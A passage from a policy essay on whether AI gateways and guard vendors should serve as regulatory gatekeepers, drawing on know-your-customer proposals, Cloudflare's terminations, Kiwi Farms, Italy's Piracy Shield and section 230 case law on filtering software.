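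Governments could easily make this worse by rewarding companies merely for having a guard. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) criticises public enforcers for treating wrongdoers leniently because they relied on outside compliance experts. It proposes giving credit only if the experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency. Without that condition, the debt collector would want the cheapest guard that satisfied the regulator.

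A duty on every vendor would help here, because strict vendors would lose fewer customers to lax ones. Premise 2 seems right for harms to outsiders, but the market probably already does a fair amount to limit harms to customers.

### What an overseer could ask for

Heim and colleagues wrote about compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for training and running AI, usually through the cloud. They describe four roles:

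- A securer protects models and data from theft and attack.
- A record keeper stores information about who used what.
- A verifier actively checks customers' identities and what they claim to be doing.
- An enforcer limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

The paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, but the paper adds that the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate those services. Applying the scheme to gateways therefore extends it. The table applies the scheme to six things an overseer might request.

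| Request | Role | What a hosted gateway or guard vendor already has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Verifier | The customer's account, payment details and keys | The identities of the people using the customer's application |
| Records | Record keeper | Logs of requests and guard decisions | Logs that the customer has switched off |
| Incident reports | A separate duty | Flagged requests and unusual traffic | Knowledge of what happened after the answer arrived |
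| Rate limits | Enforcer | A limit for each key | A good way to tell a busy hospital from a scam |
| Suspension | Enforcer | The power to cancel a key or close an account | Usually, an independent appeal |
| Rapid deployment of a new rule | Enforcer | Central control of the guard | Control over what the customer's software does with a flag |

Providers already set rate limits for commercial reasons. In May 2026, according to Ansari, Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those in its highest standard tier 4,000. An overseer could ask gateways to start new customers on a low limit and raise it after they verify their identity. This would hinder someone who sends thousands of scam emails, but it wouldn't prevent harm from a single response, such as a wrong answer about methotrexate.

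Heim and colleagues find that compute providers can already suspend accounts easily. They also suggest milder measures, such as reducing a customer's computing power or stopping only the suspicious work, and call for an appeals process. Milder measures matter even more for a gateway. Closing a clinic's account because one person abused its chatbot would cut off every patient, so the gateway operator should start with the narrowest measure available, perhaps cancelling a single API key.

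This layer is best suited to deploying new rules quickly. Suppose a medicines regulator discovers one morning that several chatbots have told patients to take methotrexate every day. Writing to every clinic could take weeks, and many clinics wouldn't know how to change their software. A hosted guard vendor could give all its medical customers a new rule that evening, set at first only to report matches, to see how often it flags harmless answers. But if the regulator drafted the rule badly, all those customers would receive the same mistake at once.

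An overseer would also have to decide which company must do what. Tuch warns that when several gatekeepers work on the same transaction, they can leave gaps between them. For example, the guard vendor, the gateway operator and the clinic might each assume that one of the others would stop a flagged answer about methotrexate.

### Know-your-customer rules

The most developed proposal for customer identification is Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), which adapts the rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. A compute provider would track each customer's total use of computation and start the checks before the customer reached a threshold. They suggest initially setting this threshold near the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million.

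A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify itself, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The provider would check these details against government registries and keep records. It would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government, and would have to pause or stop service if the government found a violation.

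This is fairly practical for training. A customer who spends tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team, so the provider already knows about the order. It also knows from its billing records how many hours each chip ran, so it can estimate the total computation without looking at the customer's code or data. Splitting the job among providers to stay below the threshold would be hard. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer evading a threshold set slightly above current models would need more than ten providers.

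Most of these advantages disappear with inference, the use of a model after training, which Egan and Heim leave out of their scheme. According to Ansari, checks on training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while checks on inference must handle a high volume of small requests, many of them written by software. Customers can also arrange to split their requests between three gateways in an afternoon. A dangerous question can cost the same fraction of a cent as a harmless one. The amount of computation is therefore a very poor guide to the danger, and someone has to look at the text.

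The number of mistakes also grows with the number of customers. Heim and colleagues describe research classifiers that could distinguish AI workloads with 95% accuracy, and warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If 5% of customers were wrongly reported, a provider with 40 large customers would report two innocent ones, while a gateway with 400,000 accounts would report 20,000.

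A gateway can verify the clinic that is its customer, but it would be unreasonable to require identification from every patient who asks about their tablets. A more sensible rule would have the gateway check the deployer and make the deployer responsible for monitoring its own users. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes similar arrangements in other industries, where regulators require firms to write contracts that let them inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. It presents this as a promising tool for regulators with little money, but warns that a badly designed version creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

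Banking also shows that such rules achieve little if nobody enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Evasion rose too, because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day and customers split their money into smaller amounts to avoid this.

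### Premise 3: gateways and guards can stop a useful share of the harm

The traffic figures show that outside gateways handle only part of AI traffic, which limits how much misuse they can reach. Ansari's September 2026 study is the most systematic assessment so far of how well the available tools work on the traffic that does pass through them.

Ansari defines twenty mechanisms for governing AI at inference. Six monitor use, for example by tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims, for example by proving which model produced an answer. Seven enforce limits, including output filters, rate limits and access suspension. The evidence is product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus a lighter survey of AWS.

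Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale. Fifteen are "currently deployable", two need two or three more years of work, two need roughly five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The fifteen include account identity, rate limits, output filtering and suspension, so most of what an overseer might request already has some commercial basis.

However, "deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology in production, so a deployable mechanism may still fail against someone trying to defeat it. Ansari therefore also rated the mechanisms against adversaries in four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner) at three levels of resources. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against users and deployers.

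| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

Seventeen mechanisms were inadequate and three were partially adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which can self-host. Output filtering, the mechanism closest to a guard, was adequate only against low-resource users and deployers.

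These numbers are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. A second rater scored the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing exactly with Ansari on five and scoring the other two one step more cautiously. Ansari had counted both as deployable, so using the second rater's scores would reduce the number of deployable mechanisms from fifteen to thirteen.

Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 for this comparison. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The 0.74 counts a near miss as partial agreement, and kappa falls to 0.53 if every disagreement counts equally. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could change either figure considerably, and Ansari cautions against reading too much into them. The check covered the readiness ratings, but the case for regulation depends more on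 the ratings against adversaries.

The results are probably optimistic for third-party gateways. Where vendors built the same mechanism differently, Ansari generally rated the design that was hardest to beat. The study also covers only model providers and large clouds, not independent gateway or guard vendors, which customers can leave more easily.

A duty on the honest clinic's guard vendor can make a real difference, because the clinic wants the guard to work and isn't looking for an alternative. Duties would also reach some careless or unskilled abusers. These benefits are a reason to enlist these gatekeepers even though they fail Kraakman's third condition when it is taken literally, since they can't prevent misconduct by wrongdoers who have alternatives.

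*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) credits online intermediaries with allowing American law to regulate lightly while still curtailing "the worst online harms", but AI gateways look better suited to common, moderate harms. Premise 3 holds for these common harms, so advocates of regulation should base their case on them.

### Premise 4: the cost is reasonable

Third-party enforcement can be expensive, as it has been for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expected their own scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a few large customers of a few rich providers. Gateways have many more customers, and some gateways are start-ups. But a hosted gateway already keeps accounts, logs and limits for its own purposes, so using them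 for oversight might not cost much.

The harm from excessive caution is harder to estimate. The digital rights group CDT (2012) argues that gatekeeping duties force intermediaries to monitor users, lead them to block legal content and discourage innovation. Tuch adds that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. A guard vendor that feared a fine for every dangerous answer might block all mention of methotrexate, including the correct advice to take it once a week. An overseer could reduce this risk by requiring vendors to take specific steps, such as installing an urgent rule within a day, instead of punishing them for each message they miss.

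The most serious drawback is the loss of privacy. A bank might report that a customer deposited $12,000 in cash, whereas a guard might process a message from a patient who thinks she is pregnant and hasn't told her husband. Ansari judges a system that monitors individual queries to be "closer in legal architecture to communications surveillance than to financial reporting", and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

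Privacy is less of a problem for the scheme that Heim and colleagues propose. It concerns a small number of companies, and they note that European data protection law restricts the use of data about people much more than data about companies. The checks they consider feasible today also rely on information such as chip hours, which does not reveal details of people's private lives. Neither point applies to a gateway that handles patients' messages.

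A defender of the proposal could point out that the guard already reads the messages, but the patient's privacy also depends heavily on what happens to them afterwards. If software checks a message and immediately deletes it, the patient loses little privacy. If the vendor stores the message, a thief or a hostile lawyer may eventually obtain it. If the vendor routinely sends messages to a government, the clinic's chatbot becomes a tool for government surveillance.

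Retention rules therefore deserve particular suspicion. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets customers opt for no retention, while Google's standard period is 90 days. A law that required vendors to keep every prompt for five years would end such arrangements, including for clinics that chose a provider because of them. The vendor would also have to protect a large collection of confidential medical information.

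Gateways and guard vendors can do much of what an overseer might want without handing over prompts. A gateway can identify its customers, limit their request rates and suspend their keys using account data alone, and a guard vendor can install a new rule and report how often it fired. Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers should often keep their records to themselves and disclose them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. This approach would also suit gateways.

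Trusted execution environments might eventually help. These are sealed areas of a computer that can prove to an outsider which code they are running. A guard inside one could show that it was running software designed to check messages and delete them. Ansari estimates that this approach is two or three years from practical use because, although the hardware exists, none of the four vendors offers it through the interface customers use to reach its models.

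On this evidence, premise 4 is plausible for duties that leave prompts where they are, and implausible for a general duty to report what people ask. Incident reports fall in between. A regulator can't work out why the guard missed the methotrexate answer without seeing the answer, and probably the question too. The vendor could remove the patient's name and date of birth first, but in a small town her illness and medicines might still identify her.

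## What happened when internet infrastructure companies moderated content

AI gateways are too new to have much of a record, but the companies that keep websites online have been in a similar position. For about a decade, campaigners, governments and copyright holders have pressed them to act against what their customers publish. These companies usually have to keep or drop a whole website, whereas a guard can refuse one question and answer the next.

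### The layers beneath a website

People who object to something online usually complain to the platform that published it, such as Facebook, which can delete a single post. Most readers never deal with the infrastructure companies that platforms rely on.

| Layer | What it provides | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The machines that store and run the site | The site goes offline until its owner moves it |
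| Delivery network | Copies of pages close to visitors, and protection from attack | The site becomes slower and easy to knock offline |
| Domain registrar | The site's name | The address stops working for every page |
| Network carrier or internet provider | The connection | People on that network can't reach the site, or sometimes its neighbours |
| Payment company | A way to charge customers | The site stays up but can't sell anything |

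Matthew Prince, chief executive of the content delivery network Cloudflare, listed most of these layers in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* and pointed out that any of them could regulate content.

When infrastructure companies act against harmful content, they can also block much that they did not target, as happened with Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members stalk and harass people. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) ran the forum's 10.1 million public posts through an automated classifier, which scored most of them as non-toxic. A company that protects such a forum has no practical way to remove only the threats. When Cloudflare stopped serving Kiwi Farms, it also accidentally cut off a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same hosting company. A similar action could cut off a harmless customer of a shared host, such as a clinic.

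### Cloudflare's three terminations

Cloudflare's best-known service protects websites from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a site so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. Controversial sites need this protection more than most. According to Vu and colleagues, a teenager with $10 can hire someone to knock a website offline.

In August 2017, after a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Cloudflare's CEO, Matthew Prince, wrote publicly that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. He was blunter in an internal email quoted in ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*, writing "I woke up this morning in a bad mood" and adding that nobody should have the power to make such a decision. According to Business Insider's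 *Cloudflare CEO*, hackers had already asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the site so they could attack it, and they took it down as soon as the protection ended. The site soon came back online through a competitor of Cloudflare.

Two years later, Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The gunman who attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a hate-filled text there just beforehand. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince linked the forum to two earlier attacks and called it "lawless by design". He wrote that Cloudflare had solved its own problem but not the internet's, and he expected 8chan to return as the Daily Stormer had, which it did.

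The third case began in August 2022, when a member of the forum Kiwi Farms made a false report that sent armed police to a Canadian trans activist. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. On August 31, Prince and Starzak explained in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* why the company would not withdraw security services over content. They compared the company to a fire department, which puts out fires even in the homes of bad people, and concluded that Cloudflare should not have the power to withdraw protection on those grounds.

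Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), the company cited an "immediate threat to human life" and said the police were moving too slowly. It denied acting directly because of the campaign, but said the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive. It asked readers not to treat the decision as a precedent.

Cloudflare dropped the first site over a false claim about the company, the second for inspiring murders and the third because of an emergency. It would have been hard to predict the third decision from the first two. Techdirt's *Everyone's Mad At Cloudflare; Is There Room For Principled Takes On Moderation?* calls for settling on principles, arguing that deciding case by case will end in a mess.

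Prince and Starzak also report that each of the first two terminations prompted authoritarian governments to make many more attempts to get Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own reasons back to it. They name no governments and give no figures, and the claim supports the policy they were defending. It is still plausible, because such requests are easy to make. Prince had worried about this in 2017. Until then, Cloudflare's transparency reports had truthfully stated that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure.

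A guard vendor sells content blocking, so if a government asks it to block a topic, it can object to blocking that topic but can't say that it doesn't block content. The public would also be much less likely to notice if the vendor complied than if Cloudflare dropped a well-known forum. The vendor could add a category to its guard, and users would just see a few more refusals.

Cloudflare probably showed restraint because its tools were so blunt. Each termination was public and the chief executive had to explain it, and the company made only three such exceptions in five years. No one will publicly explain each prompt that a guard refuses. A guard's decision does less damage than a termination, but guards make enormous numbers of decisions, and hardly anyone reviews them.

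### What happened to Kiwi Farms

There is unusually good data on Kiwi Farms because Vu and colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre had been copying its posts for years. They combined these posts with messages from its Telegram channels and traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb.

At first, Cloudflare's decision made the forum more popular. Searches for it rose sevenfold, and visits jumped by at least half for a few days. Posting fell by only about 20%, because the forum was still available at a Russian address protected by another company, DDoS-Guard.

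DDoS-Guard stopped protecting the forum two days later. Another protection company and a domain provider followed, and in October several of the large carriers that connect the internet's networks refused to carry the forum's traffic. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and for another week in October. It then stabilised at roughly half its earlier level of posts, users and traffic.

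In the study, a core of about 9% of members had written 80% of the posts. About half of this core posted again after Cloudflare acted, compared with 13% of other members. Both figures probably exaggerate the losses, because they count everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who had lost interest years before. The fall in daily activity is a better guide to the losses. The publicity also brought in about 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were at least twice as toxic as before for the first two weeks.

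The campaigners wanted less harassment, and nobody knows whether they got it. Vu and colleagues had no data on what happened to victims offline.

The owner of Kiwi Farms, who calls himself Null, spent the following months replacing the services he had lost. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how he bought servers, spread them over several countries and wrote his own system for filtering out attacks. When Cloudflare had a major outage in November 2025, X and ChatGPT became hard to reach but Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen doesn't think this makes such terminations pointless, since most sites have nobody with Null's skill and determination.

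The equivalent move in AI is self-hosting, which is much easier. Null needed a network that the public could reach even while it was under attack, but someone running a private model doesn't need anyone else to find it. A forum also loses casual members when its address keeps changing, while a scammer with a private model has no audience to lose. A rule for gateways would therefore probably hinder people who want to evade it less than the campaign hindered Kiwi Farms.

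The half that Kiwi Farms lost is more relevant to careless and half-hearted misuse, because many people gave up when the forum became annoying to reach.

Timing also mattered, because Cloudflare alone achieved little and the forum went offline only when other companies acted within days of each other. Vu and colleagues doubt that a government could match this by taking each company to court in turn, since the time between actions would grow from hours to months. A government trying to cut someone off from hosted AI would have the same difficulty if it had to deal with gateways one at a time.

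### Whether infrastructure should be neutral

These cases are part of a long argument about whether companies at the lower layers should judge content at all. In *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019), Cloudflare divides internet services into two groups. Curators, such as search engines and social networks, analyse content as their business, so people expect them to judge it. Infrastructure companies only provide access, and people would feel spied on if those companies judged what they carried. Cloudflare concludes that a curator can reasonably write its own rules and hear its own appeals, but that outsiders should set and apply the rules for infrastructure.

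Critics think Cloudflare's neutrality is too convenient for the company. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and online crime, objects to Cloudflare's habit of answering complaints by pointing out that it does not host the site. Spamhaus found that every domain from one registrar that it had seen on Cloudflare's name servers was involved in phishing. Carpenter (2022) argued in *Cloudflare didn't want cybersecurity companies silencing speech* that anti-trans harassers had taken advantage of the company's generosity.

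The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to the Daily Stormer termination. Fortune (2017) reported that the group warned that others would soon use the same tactics against people it agreed with, and noted that security services often have few competitors. In 2022 the EFF initially described the Kiwi Farms decision as an intervention by an infrastructure company too, but later changed its mind.

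Then it retracted that description. EFF (2022) still maintains that essential infrastructure should be neutral, but says delivery networks mostly don't qualify, because a site that loses one can nearly always find a substitute. Kiwi Farms had returned with the help of a free bot-detection tool, though its pages loaded slightly more slowly. EFF classes undersea cables and basic protocols as essential, and puts payment processors and app stores just below, since few people can realistically manage without them.

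EFF's test is close to the condition that a chokepoint must be hard to avoid, and it seems better than asking what a company calls itself. But the example makes the test look stronger than it is. Kiwi Farms had a very capable operator and was still offline for about two weeks. A women's shelter under the same attack might never have come back online, and EFF accepts that the answer can depend on the resources of whoever loses the service.

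AI gateways clearly fail EFF's test for essential infrastructure because they are easy to replace. A gateway that refused to serve a political party would inconvenience the party more than silence it. That could change if a few gateways dominated the market, or if all gateways used the same guard.

Cloudflare's own test gives a different result, which is less comfortable for the company because it now sells an AI gateway with guardrails. In 2019 it wrote that its products did not yet organise, analyse or promote content, and that this might have implications for it in the future. A guard only analyses content, so it counts as curation under Cloudflare's definition, while the gateway's routing still looks like infrastructure. A vendor that sells both can't sensibly claim neutrality for the whole product, though it could for the part that only forwards requests.

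Unlike Facebook, though, a guard vendor leaves most of the judgement to its customers. Cloudflare's principle that the organisations closest to the content judge it best would support letting the clinic control the guard's settings. It gives much less support to a vendor that adds its own categories that customers can't see or turn off.

### Payment companies and adult games

The 2025 dispute over adult computer games supports EFF's view that payment companies have more power than delivery networks. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, objected to games depicting rape and incest on two online stores, Steam and itch.io. In July it published an open letter asking executives at Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop processing payments for the stores.

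Within days Valve, the company that owns Steam, had banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It removed a large number of adult games, many of them about incest. About a week later itch.io went further and hid all its adult games from search and browsing, including free ones. It said it had to act urgently to protect its ability to take payments and would review the games afterwards.

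At the end of July, itch.io began restoring the free games to its search results. Paid games had to wait while it looked for companies willing to process the payments, because Stripe, one of its processors, had said it could not support sexually explicit content. Most of the games Valve had removed stayed off Steam.

It was hard to find anyone who admitted making the decision. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases on its network. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had instead dealt with the processors and their banks, which then cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both accounts could be true, because a vague rule can make processors and banks nervous enough to cause a ban that nobody ordered.

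AI services have similar chains. A deployer may depend on a gateway, which depends on model providers and on companies that process its card payments. If a model provider or payment company worried about its reputation, the gateway might drop a whole class of customers to be safe, as itch.io did, without being told which prompts were the problem. Constitutional limits on threats by officials would not protect the gateway from a private campaign group. If Stripe completes its reported purchase of OpenRouter, it will be both the payment company and the gateway.

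A guard would at least allow a narrower response. itch.io had to hide everything while people checked the games, whereas a gateway could block sexual content for the affected customers and let their other requests through. The gateway company might not do this, though, because checking carefully costs money and the company applying the pressure rarely bears the consequences of mistakes.

The leverage is also far from universal. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal banned Kiwi Farms in 2016, and Vu and colleagues found no effect on the forum's activity. Payment companies can ruin a shop, which gateways can't do, but they have little power over a group that isn't selling anything.

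### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italian law requires infrastructure companies to block content, and the blocking has been on a much larger scale than in any of the voluntary cases. Copyright holders, originally football broadcasters, report illegal streams through a platform called Piracy Shield. Internet providers must then block the stream's domain name or IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the network) within 30 minutes.

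According to *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, neither the communications regulator, AGCOM, nor the internet provider assesses the copyright holder's evidence before a block takes effect. The copyright holder uploads the evidence with each request and is legally responsible for its accuracy. The process is fast because blocking a football stream achieves nothing once the match is over.

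Italy's Piracy Shield platform started in February 2024. By January 2026 it had disabled over 65,000 domain names and around 14,000 IP addresses, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*. By October the totals had passed 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

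Many unrelated websites can share an IP address, so blocking one site's address can block the others too. In the first month, a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, a copyright holder reported a Google address that Google Drive and YouTube relied on, and Italians lost both services for several hours.

AGCOM doesn't publish its blocklist, so Sommese and colleagues used a leaked copy, which they checked against two websites where people can look up individual addresses. They then searched for other sites that depended on the blocked addresses and names, found 1,931 that still responded, and looked at each one. They classed 617 as related to streaming and could not classify 804. The remaining 510 were legitimate sites unrelated to streaming.

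Another 665 legitimate sites had been affected earlier but no longer were when the researchers looked. Affected sites had been blocked for about 320 days on average. An Italian marketing company was unreachable from within the country. A car mechanic and a nunnery were less affected, each losing only one of the two servers that direct visitors to their sites. These totals are minimums, because the researchers could not see every site and counted only those they could confirm by eye.

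About 1% of the IP addresses on the list, 131 in all, caused 508 of the 510 errors. At least 451 addresses stayed blocked after the pirates had stopped using them and new users had taken them over. Checking whether an address was shared, and letting old blocks expire, might have prevented most of the known damage. France also blocks sports streams, but only for a limited time, and Sommese and colleagues think this is probably why it has had few complaints.

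Spain has had worse problems with a similar system, in which internet providers block shared IP addresses on football match days. *Spain's LALIGA piracy blocks knocked out 500,000+ innocent websites* (The Next Web, 2026) reports on a six-month study by the censorship watchdog OONI, which found that the blocks affected the sites of Amnesty International and Greenpeace, among others.

Nobody knows how much piracy the Italian system prevents. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 4,039 later pointed to at least one new IP address not on the blocklist. Some of those moves may have been routine, but many pirates seem to have changed addresses and continued operating.

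Cloudflare refused to join Piracy Shield. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered it to block the listed sites, relying partly on the European Union's Digital Services Act (*Delibera 49/25/CONS*, 2025). Cloudflare argues that Piracy Shield violates the same act, because private companies decide what to block and website owners can't object beforehand. Nemeroff and Terrell set out Cloudflare's case in *Standing up for the open Internet*, and add that the European Commission sent a letter in June 2025 criticising the lack of oversight.

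AGCOM's board voted on December 29, 2025 to fine Cloudflare about €14 million and notified the company on January 8 (L'Indipendente, 2026). One commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the fine. Nemeroff and Terrell say that the law caps such fines at 2% of a company's revenue in Italy, which would have been about €140,000, and that AGCOM used Cloudflare's worldwide revenue instead.

The regional administrative court for Lazio, which covers Rome, dismissed Cloudflare's challenges to the fine and the blocking order in full on June 24, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* dates the ruling to July 17, perhaps because the court published it then. Cloudflare announced the next day that it would appeal, which would take the case to the Council of State, Italy's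 highest administrative court. Cundò (2026) reported in *Piracy Shield, il TAR Lazio conferma la legittimità del sistema* that Italy's second-division football league welcomed the ruling.

Piracy Shield is the closest real example of the rapid rule a medicines regulator might want guard vendors to install after a run of bad methotrexate advice. A guard would avoid Piracy Shield's worst technical problem because it checks the text itself, so it wouldn't block one clinic for what another wrote. But a gateway would recreate that problem if it suspended a key that many clinics shared through one software company.

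A badly written guard rule can also last as long as a bad IP block, because patients who never see a correct warning don't know it is missing. Secrecy made such errors hard to find in Italy, and library filters and shared lists of known abuse images have similar problems. If the clinic had kept its own logs, it could at least check them.

The fine is more directly relevant to AI. Italy has shown that a country can order a foreign intermediary to block content and fine it for refusing. Cloudflare's fine was about a hundred times what the company thinks the law allows. Cloudflare already sells an AI gateway, so a regulator that wanted it to filter prompts could try the same approach.

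## Legal protection for companies that block too much

Italy fined Cloudflare for refusing to block, but American law often protects companies that block, even when they block things they shouldn't have. Their main protection is section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, a safe harbour (a rule that shields companies from liability) that Congress passed in 1996 largely to help parents keep pornography off home computers. It probably covers most over-blocking by guard vendors, but it probably doesn't cover a guard that rewrites answers.

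### Two safe harbours for blocking

Congress was reacting to two court rulings in New York. In 1991 a court held that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for content it passively carried. In 1995 another court held that a rival service, Prodigy, was responsible for what users posted, because Prodigy had chosen to filter its message boards. A company was therefore safer if it didn't filter at all. According to the history in the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), Representative Chris Cox warned that this was deterring software companies from making filters for parents. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and it has decided most of the important cases on this provision.)

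Section 230(c)(2) has two parts.

| | Part (A) | Part (B) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Restricting access to material | Giving others the technical means to restrict access to material |
| Good faith | Required | Not mentioned |
| Typical defendant | An email service that moves a message to spam | A company that sells antivirus software |
| In the clinic example | The clinic, when its software blocks an answer | The vendor that supplied the guard |

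Both parts cover any material that the company or its user considers sexually indecent, too violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects it.

Part (A) requires good faith, which plaintiffs can dispute. The Republican National Committee sued Google over fundraising emails that Gmail had sent to spam folders, alleging political bias. In the 2023 ruling in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, the judge called it "a close case" but dismissed the claims because the committee hadn't alleged enough to show bad faith. *Section 230 Protects Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2023) points out that the dismissal spared Google expensive pre-trial evidence gathering. The committee tried again, and *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, also by Goldman, reports that in 2024 the judge refused Google section 230 protection but still dismissed the claims.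 An appeals panel upheld Google's win in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports that the panel relied on a different point, that under California law Google isn't a "common carrier" like an airline.

A guard vendor would much rather rely on Part (B), which usually fits its business. Lakera returns a flag and the clinic's software does the blocking, so Lakera supplies the means and the clinic restricts access. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fits less clearly because it replaces the answer on Amazon's own servers. A plaintiff could argue that Amazon itself restricts access and therefore has to show good faith.

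### Zango and the antivirus company

Zango offered free videos, games and music to people who installed its software and agreed to look at adverts. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and obstructed them. Zango sued Kaspersky for interfering with its business, alleging that users faced constant warnings until they gave up, and that anyone who clicked "Allow" to download a Zango program got a second warning and couldn't install it.

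Kaspersky won in the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango argued mainly that Congress had meant to protect companies that provide access to content, not companies that sell filters. The judges disagreed because of the statute's definitions. Section 230 protects an "interactive computer service", which includes an "access software provider", and that term covers anyone whose software can "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content". The service must also let multiple users reach a computer server, and Kaspersky's did because its customers' software fetched new malware definitions from its update servers.

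Zango also complained that Kaspersky overrode the wishes of people who wanted Zango's programs. The judges thought this didn't matter, even if true, because customers had chosen to buy and install Kaspersky's software. If they were unhappy with it, they could uninstall it and buy something less strict.

Zango also argued that its software wasn't "objectionable" in the statute's sense and that Part (B) implicitly requires good faith, but it raised both arguments too late for the court to consider them.

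Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a vendor could use Part (B) to block content for anticompetitive purposes or "merely at its malicious whim". His example was a web browser that secretly removed search results critical of the company that made it. People who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to change browsers. Kaspersky said its software warned users before it blocked anything, but conceded that its legal protection didn't depend on the warning.

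Fisher's worry applies better to AI guards than to the Kaspersky software in his case, because Kaspersky's customers at least saw a pop-up. A patient who gets a bland reply from a clinic's chatbot can't tell whether the guard blocked a better one.

### Blocking a competitor

A case much like Fisher's example came up ten years later. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software began quarantining Enigma's two main products. Enigma alleged that this was retaliation for a lawsuit against a Malwarebytes affiliate. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading them. When Enigma offered customers an installer that disabled Malwarebytes, Malwarebytes allegedly responded by blocking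 all of Enigma's websites.

The trial judge, Edward Davila, thought the Zango case settled the matter and dismissed the suit. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit reversed him by two votes to one. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a vendor objects to for anticompetitive reasons. The statute's stated aims include preserving a competitive market and maximising users' control over what they receive. The majority reasoned that people who buy security software don't expect it to block good products to hurt a rival.

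The majority rejected Enigma's more ambitious argument, which would have limited "objectionable" to sexual or violent material. It thought Congress had probably used a vague phrase to cover unwanted content that nobody could identify in the 1990s. This part of the ruling helps guard vendors a good deal, because they block prompt injection, which Congress did not have in mind.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She found nothing in the statute that treated competitors differently, and thought that if Congress had written it too broadly, Congress should fix it. Her reading of the text is hard to rebut. The majority's rule is better policy, but it gives every blocked company a reason to call itself a competitor.

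Asurvio sold software that updates drivers, the small programs that let a computer work with its printer or graphics card. Malwarebytes flagged the software, removed the flag after an outside firm certified it as clean, and later flagged it again. Asurvio argued that it competed with Malwarebytes because its terms and conditions offered telephone help with removing malware.

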